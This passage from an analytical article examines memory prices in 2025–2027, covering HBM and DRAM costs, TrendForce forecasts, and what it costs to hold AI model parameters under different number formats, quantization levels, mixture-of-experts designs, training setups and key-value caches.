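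That gave suppliers leverage in negotiations for 2027, because they could threaten to use the wafers for DDR5 instead. If HBM takes 2.5 to 2.9 times as many wafers per bit, it must sell for about $4.80–5.60 per gigabit to earn as much per wafer as ordinary DRAM at $1.92. The top of TrendForce's range for HBM4 and the asking price for HBM4E both reach that level, but the forecast average of $3.70 doesn't.

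If ordinary DRAM rises from $1.92 per gigabit as TrendForce forecasts, it would average about $2.30–2.70 in 2027. HBM would then cost about one and a half times as much per gigabit, still a much smaller premium than its extra production cost would suggest. TechInsights expects the premium to keep widening through the rest of the decade.

### HBM's share of accelerator cost

Epoch AI estimates that HBM's share of spending on components for AI chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon rose from 52% in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the fourth quarter of 2025. When all component costs are varied to opposite extremes, the share ranges from 42% to 62% in the earlier quarter and from 54% to 73% in the later one, so the increase is likely but its size is uncertain.

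The share is lower for some chips. The B200's $2,900 of HBM is 45% of its estimated $6,400 production cost, which includes about $1,000 for packaging failures that destroy the attached processor and memory. Without this loss, HBM's share would be 54%. In 2024 Patel and colleagues gave higher figures of at least 50% for Nvidia's H100 and at least 60% for the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200.

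Part of the increase in memory spending comes from putting more memory on each accelerator. The B200 has 2.4 times as much HBM as the H100, so spending would have risen even at a constant price per gigabyte. Micron's Sreeramaneni said memory now makes up around 90% of the silicon in a package with two processors.

If HBM prices rose by 122% and nothing else changed, HBM's share would go from 63% to 79%. Chip designers are trying to limit the increase by choosing shorter HBM4 stacks, and TrendForce expects 8-layer stacks to become more common than 12-layer ones in the second half of 2027. An 8-layer stack costs 10–20% more per gigabyte but holds a third less memory, so the whole stack costs about 20–27% less.

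These are shares of the chip designer's component costs, and they exclude servers, networking and buildings. HBM is a much smaller share of what buyers pay. Epoch AI estimates the B200's gross margin at about 80%, which implies a selling price of around $32,000. The HBM cost is about 9% of that price.

### Did HBM prices rise from 2023 to 2025?

Ma and Patterson find that HBM's price per gigabyte rose 35% from 2023 to 2025, while DDR4's fell by almost half between 2022 and 2025. They attribute the HBM increase to the growing difficulty of making and packaging taller stacks of denser chips, and expect the two prices to keep diverging in the long term.

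The HBM prices come from a single Citi Research report published in 2024, so the 2025 price must be a forecast. The DDR4 prices are for consumer modules and start a year earlier, when prices were still high, which accounts for much of the apparent divergence between the two.

The divergence then reversed in 2026. HBM will probably remain more expensive over the long term because it costs more to produce, but its price premium could grow indefinitely only if the gap in production costs kept growing too.

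### Slow cell shrinking, stacking and demand

Ordinary DRAM still becomes cheaper to make each year, so slower cell shrinking can't by itself make HBM more expensive. If the DRAM in HBM had also become about 7% cheaper each year, as ordinary DRAM did, its cost would have fallen by 14% between 2023 and 2025. Other causes would then have had to raise HBM's price by 56% to produce the 35% increase that Ma and Patterson report (1.35 ÷ 0.865 = 1.56).

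Slower shrinking has removed most of the savings that would once have offset those causes. At the old rate of decline, 29% a year, the cost of the DRAM would have halved in two years. With the same 56% increase from other causes, HBM's price would have fallen 21% instead of rising 35%. This is an upper estimate of the effect, since cheaper cells don't reduce the cost of stacking or the supplier's profit by the same percentage.

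Slow DRAM scaling also accounts for some of the cost of taller stacks, because manufacturers have added layers to make up for it. The largest HBM stack grew from 8 gibibytes in 2016 to 64 in 2026. Capacity per chip quadrupled, and the maximum number of layers doubled from 8 to 16. If chip capacity had doubled every two years, it would have grown 32-fold, and manufacturers could have reached 64 gibibytes without adding layers.

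Demand explains most of the increase in HBM prices that TrendForce forecasts for 2027. HBM4 is expected to grow from 31% to 51% of shipments, but that shift would raise the average price by only about 7% if each generation kept its 2026 price. HBM4 is also expected to become 46–168% more expensive in one year, and the cost of making it almost certainly won't rise that much.

Han (2026), in *HBM prices set to double in 2027*, reports that industry sources attribute rising prices to HBM4's production cost, demand for Nvidia's Rubin platform, and long-term contracts that tie up DRAM capacity. Production cost helps explain why HBM4 is more expensive than HBM3E, but demand and scarce wafers better explain why HBM4's price is rising.

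Supply is growing too slowly to prevent the increase. TrendForce expects Samsung and SK hynix to raise their combined TSV capacity by 42%, from 380,000 to 540,000 wafers a month, by the end of 2027. It expects capacity for packaging HBM with processors to grow 83% over the same period, which would make memory the tighter limit on accelerator production.

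## What it costs to hold a model's parameters in memory

An AI model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers it learns during training and then uses to calculate its answers. A computer has to keep them in fast memory while the model runs. The cost of that memory is:

memory cost per parameter = bytes per parameter × price per byte × number of copies

A trillion parameters at one byte each fill about 1,000 gigabytes. At the cheapest retail price of April 2025, one copy cost about $1,600:

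10¹² parameters × 1 byte × $1.56 ÷ 10⁹ bytes = $1,560

By December 2026 the same amount of memory cost almost nine times as much, partly because the later price is for DDR5 instead of DDR4:

| Memory | Price per gigabyte | One trillion parameters at one byte | Parameters per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest retail DDR4, April 2025 | $1.56 | $1,560 | 641 million |
| Cheapest retail DDR5, December 2026 | about $13.60 | $13,600 | 74 million |
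| Average of all HBM, 2026 | $13.36 | $13,360 | 75 million |
| Average of all DRAM, Q3 2026 | $15.20 | $15,200 | 66 million |
| HBM4, 2027 forecast | $24–44 | $24,000–44,000 | 23–42 million |

The last row uses TrendForce's forecast, as reported by EconoTimes. All these costs are about 7% too high, because a trillion bytes fill only 931 gigabytes of memory at 2³⁰ bytes each. That error is small compared with the differences between the prices.

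### Number formats

Most formats represent a parameter in a binary version of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, a few give the exponent, which sets the range, and the rest give the fraction, which sets the precision.

- Four bytes (FP32) leave 23 bits for the fraction, enough for about seven decimal digits.
- Two bytes (BF16) keep the same range but have only 7 fraction bits, or two to three digits.
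- One byte (FP8) usually has 4 exponent bits and 3 fraction bits, so there are only eight steps between one power of two and the next.
- Half a byte (FP4) can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives.

Eight sizes are too few for a whole model, so half-byte formats divide the parameters into small blocks and give each block its own scale. If the largest parameter in a block is 0.06, a scale of 0.01 lets the format store it as 6. A parameter of 0.023 becomes 2.3, which rounds to 2, so the computer reads it back as 0.02. But a single outlier can make the small parameters in its block round to zero. If the block also contains a parameter of 0.6, the scale has to be 0.1, so 0.023 becomes 0.23, which rounds to zero.

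The two main half-byte formats differ in how parameters share a scale. In MXFP4, 32 parameters share a one-byte scale that has to be a power of two. In Nvidia's NVFP4, 16 parameters share a one-byte scale that can take finer steps. Including the scales, MXFP4 uses 4.25 bits (0.53 bytes) per parameter and NVFP4 uses 4.5 bits (0.56 bytes).

NVFP4 is more accurate than MXFP4 because it uses smaller blocks and finer scales. *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026) found an average accuracy gap of 10% between the two formats, then reduced it to under 1% with two changes to how MXFP4 rounds and scales numbers.

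### How much accuracy half a byte loses

Large models lose little accuracy when each parameter is stored in half a byte instead of one byte. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) compares the two formats on a Korean model with 688 billion parameters. Across eleven tests, the average score fell from 78.95 with one byte to 78.19 with half a byte. The largest losses were about 2.5 points each, on two mathematics tests, while three scores rose slightly. The half-byte version could still find a fact hidden anywhere in a text of 512,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

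The smaller format reduced the model's minimum memory from 646 to 370 GB. This is a cut of 43%, not 50%, because of the block scales and because only part of the model uses the half-byte format. At the average HBM price of 2026, those 276 GB cost about $3,700 per copy, so the developers gave up less than a point of accuracy to save that much. (The report seems to use binary gigabytes here, since 688 billion bytes are 641 binary gigabytes. It gives the model's predecessor in decimal gigabytes, so its comparison between the two models makes the saving look larger than it was.)

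Storing parameters in four bits saves the most money on the largest models, which also lose the least performance. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. With four-bit parameters, the largest model lost 0.6 points and the 32-billion-parameter model lost 1.1, while the smallest models lost up to 6.9.

Compressing parameters below four bits each soon causes a sharp loss of accuracy. *StrataFlux* (2026) reports the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and it was 10.32 with 16-bit parameters, 10.90 with three-bit parameters and 15.97 with two-bit ones. Both compressed versions also stored the model's working memory as four-bit values, so compressing the parameters accounts for only part of the first increase but almost all of the second. Going from three bits to two saved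 just 0.9 GB out of 10.1 GB, because the working memory for a long text took up much of the space.

### A current model

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is one of the largest models whose parameters anyone can download. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each and 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*).

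The model is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, whose model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists MXFP4 as the parameter format. Moonshot rounded the parameters during the later stages of training, so that the model could learn to compensate for the errors. Counting the block scales, 2.8 trillion MXFP4 parameters need about 1,490 GB:

| Format | Memory | Retail, April 2025 | Retail, December 2026 | HBM4, 2027 forecast |
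|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bytes | 5,600 GB | $8,700 | $76,000 | $134,000–246,000 |
| One byte | 2,800 GB | $4,400 | $38,000 | $67,000–123,000 |
| MXFP4 | 1,490 GB | $2,300 | $20,000 | $36,000–66,000 |
| 2.5 bits | 875 GB | $1,400 | $12,000 | $21,000–39,000 |

The 2.5-bit row is based on QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, a compressed version of Kimi K3 that runs on one server with eight of Nvidia's H200 accelerators. Such a server has 1,128 GB of HBM, too little for the MXFP4 version. Anyone who already owns one server can use the smaller format instead of buying a second, which would cost far more than 615 GB of memory.

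### Smaller formats and cheaper memory

Going from four bytes to half a byte cuts the memory cost to an eighth, but a developer can do this only once. If memory prices fall 15% a year, they take 12.8 years to achieve the same saving (ln 8 ÷ −ln 0.85). Other rates give very different times:

| Yearly fall in price | Where the rate comes from | Years to fall to an eighth | Years to fall to a tenth | 1,000 GB ten years after April 2025 |
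|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | Retail prices, 1957–2018 | 4.7 | 5.2 | $18 |
| 15% | Retail prices, 2010–2018 | 12.8 | 14.2 | $310 |
| 8% | Retail prices, 2010–2026 | 24.9 | 27.6 | $680 |

The last column starts from $1,560 and assumes that prices return to their earlier trend after the shortage. If prices fell at the old rate, the memory to hold a trillion parameters would cost less than a restaurant meal by 2035. If they fell 8% a year, it would still cost almost half as much as in 2025.

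When DRAM prices fell by 36% a year, cutting each parameter from four bytes to half a byte saved as much as waiting just under five years for prices to fall. At 8% a year, it saves as much as waiting about 25 years, so developers now have a much stronger reason to accept a small loss of accuracy. But they have already used up most of this saving. Large models generally started from two bytes rather than four, so moving to half a byte reduced their memory by a factor of four. A format with one bit per parameter, if it worked, would reduce it by only another factor of four, equivalent to about eight and a half years of price decline at 15% a year.

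The shortage has cancelled the eightfold saving that retail buyers would get from storing each parameter in half a byte instead of four. Memory for a trillion parameters at half a byte each cost $6,800 in December 2026, slightly more than the $6,240 it cost at four bytes each in April 2025.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most layers contain many groups of parameters, called experts, and a small network called a router selects a few of them for each token. Kimi K3 has 896 experts per layer and uses 16 of them for each token, plus 2 that process every token. The largest *K2-Horizon* model uses 8 of 192 experts, and its experts hold 97% of its parameters.

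The computer has to keep all the experts in memory because the router chooses again for every token. If its choices are independent and spread evenly, the share of a layer's experts that a text of n tokens uses at least once is:

1 − (1 − 16 ÷ 896)ⁿ

This comes to 84% after 100 tokens and 99% after 256, which is less than a page of text. Real routers choose some experts more often than others, so the last few may take longer to be used, but no large part of the model goes unused for long.

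Fetching experts from cheaper storage each time the router selects them is usually too slow. At 4.25 bits each, 104 billion parameters take up 55 GB. According to Ma and Patterson, a flash card can be read at 4 GB per second, so loading them would take about 14 seconds per token. Keeping the most frequently used experts in DRAM would help, but not enough for a conversation at normal speed.

A mixture-of-experts model therefore needs enough memory for all its parameters, but does roughly the amount of computation its active parameters require. Kimi K3.1 Pro holds 27 parameters for every one it uses on a given token. Its developers spend a lot on memory in return for less computation, a trade that becomes less attractive if computation keeps getting cheaper faster than memory does.

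### Training needs more memory

The formula covers a finished model. During training, the computer also has to store how each parameter should change. In a common recipe with the Adam optimizer, each parameter takes up 16 bytes:

| Stored for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| The parameter in the format used for calculation | 2 |
| Its gradient (the direction in which to change it) | 2 |
| A more precise master copy | 4 |
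| Running average of the gradient | 4 |
| Running average of the squared gradient | 4 |

During training, a trillion parameters need 16,000 GB of memory, or 16 bytes each. That is about 30 times as much as the finished model needs at half a byte per parameter, and it costs about $214,000 at the average HBM price of 2026. Some optimizers save 4 bytes per parameter by keeping one running average instead of two. Training also stores intermediate results for every layer, which take up more memory when the model processes more text at once.

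Smaller formats save less memory during training. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens with half-byte calculations, with results close to those of one-byte training. But this mainly speeds up the calculations. If the master copy and running averages stay at 4 bytes each, they alone take up 12 of the original 16 bytes.

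Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising tasks, usually requires a second copy of the parameters to generate the practice answers. The two copies have to round numbers in the same way. Training of A.X K2 became unstable and then collapsed when the two copies used different one-byte formats.

### Long texts

A running model also stores notes on every token it has read or written, known as the key-value cache. In a standard design, each layer saves two sets of numbers per token, so the cache takes up:

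2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head. At two bytes per number, each token needs 131,072 bytes for its keys and values, so a text of 131,072 tokens needs 17.2 GB. The parameters take up about 16 GB, so the total agrees with the 33.2 GB in *StrataFlux*.

All users can share the parameters, but each needs a separate cache. If ten people work on texts of that length at the same time, the caches take up 172 GB, while the parameters still take up 16 GB. For a small model with many users and long texts, holding the parameters is therefore a small part of the total memory cost.

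Newer designs make the cache smaller. Of Kimi K3's 93 layers, 69 use a kind of attention that keeps a fixed-size summary, so only the other 24 layers need a cache that grows with the length of the text. Designers can also use fewer bits to store each number in the cache, as *StrataFlux* does.

### Bandwidth

The processor has to read the parameters it uses from memory to produce each token, so the memory must be fast as well as large. According to Ma and Patterson's figures, DDR5 delivers 0.8 GB per second for each gigabyte of capacity, and HBM4 delivers 34. A model that fills its memory and uses every parameter for each token can therefore produce at most 0.8 tokens per second for one user with DDR5, and 34 with HBM4.

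A mixture-of-experts model reads much less per token. Kimi K3.1 Pro fits in 24 DDR5 modules of 64 GB, as many as a server with two processors can use at full speed if each takes 12, the number that *The Future of Memory* gives for recent ones. At 51 GB per second each, the modules together deliver 1,224 GB per second:

1,224 ÷ 55 = 22 tokens per second

Actual speed would be lower, but one person could hold a conversation with the model without any HBM. Avoiding HBM would have saved a lot of money on memory before its price premium disappeared in 2026. After that, it saved almost nothing on memory, although a buyer could still avoid the cost of the accelerators.

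The advantage shrinks with many users. If the server processes 256 tokens at once, each for a different person, the tokens together use nearly all the experts, so the server has to read almost the whole model at every step. HBM is then needed again, though each read serves all 256 people.

Ma and Patterson also propose high-bandwidth flash, which would stack flash chips the way HBM stacks DRAM chips. They estimate that each stack would hold 512 GB and read as fast as HBM4. Three stacks could hold Kimi K3.1 Pro in its half-byte format, compared with 32 stacks of HBM4 at 48 GB each. Flash wears out when a computer keeps rewriting it, but a finished model's parameters don't change. The key-value cache changes constantly, so it would have to stay in DRAM.

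### Sharing a copy

In a busy service, each user's share of the cost of holding parameters is tiny. The 4-bit version of A.X K2 processed 20,300 tokens per second on one server when users sent texts of about 120,000 tokens. Its 370 GB of parameters would cost about $4,900 to hold at the average HBM price of 2026, or 11 cents an hour if spread over five years. At full load, the server processes 73 million tokens an hour, so this memory costs about 0.15 cents per million tokens. Someone who kept the same copy for private use and processed a million tokens a day would pay $2.70 per million, about 1,800 times as much.

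A service with more users than one copy of a model can handle needs more copies, but they can be partial. During reinforcement learning, A.X K2's developers gave each of eight accelerators its own copy of the attention parameters, which relate the tokens to one another, while the accelerators shared a single set of experts. The system produced 1.6 times as many tokens per second as one that divided the attention parameters among the accelerators. If experts make up 97% of the model, as in *K2-Horizon*, and each of the eight accelerators holds its own copy of the rest, the number of copies in the formula is 1.21 (0.97 + 8 × 0.03) rather than 8.

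### When memory limits model size

Memory price limits the size of a model most directly when one person or a small organization runs it alone. In April 2025, $200 bought 128 GB of memory, enough to hold about 230 billion parameters in NVFP4. In December 2026 it bought less than 15 GB, enough for about 26 billion. The operating system and the key-value cache also need memory, so the model has to be smaller than these figures.

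Data centres face a different limit, because HBM comes attached to an accelerator and they have to buy both. Epoch AI's estimates imply that an Nvidia B200 with 192 GB of HBM sells for around $32,000, or $167 per gigabyte. Holding a trillion parameters at one byte each takes six B200s, which cost $192,000 but contain only about $17,000 worth of HBM. If HBM became twice as expensive and Nvidia passed on only the extra cost, the price of a B200 would rise by 9%. If Nvidia kept its gross margin at 80%, the price would rise by about 45%. How much memory prices affect the cost of running large models therefore depends heavily on how accelerator makers set their own prices.

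A memory shortage can also lead manufacturers to put less memory in each accelerator. According to 凤凰网's *AI“吃内存”，DRAM四季度价格还要涨20%* (2026), Nvidia was considering 8-layer HBM stacks for its Rubin Ultra accelerator, which would cut its memory by a third but let the same supply of DRAM chips equip 50% more accelerators. A model that just filled the larger memory would then need 50% more accelerators to hold the same parameters. The change would suit services that are short of computing power, but not those that need accelerators mainly for their memory.

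Training a very large model usually costs its developer far more than the memory needed to hold it. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. With 104 billion active parameters and an assumed 30 trillion tokens, that is 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations. An accelerator that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would need 13 million hours, or $26 million at $2 an hour. The same money would buy enough HBM4 at the forecast price to hold 400–700 copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The price of memory is therefore unlikely to stop a well-funded developer from training a larger model, but it can limit who is able to run the model afterward.
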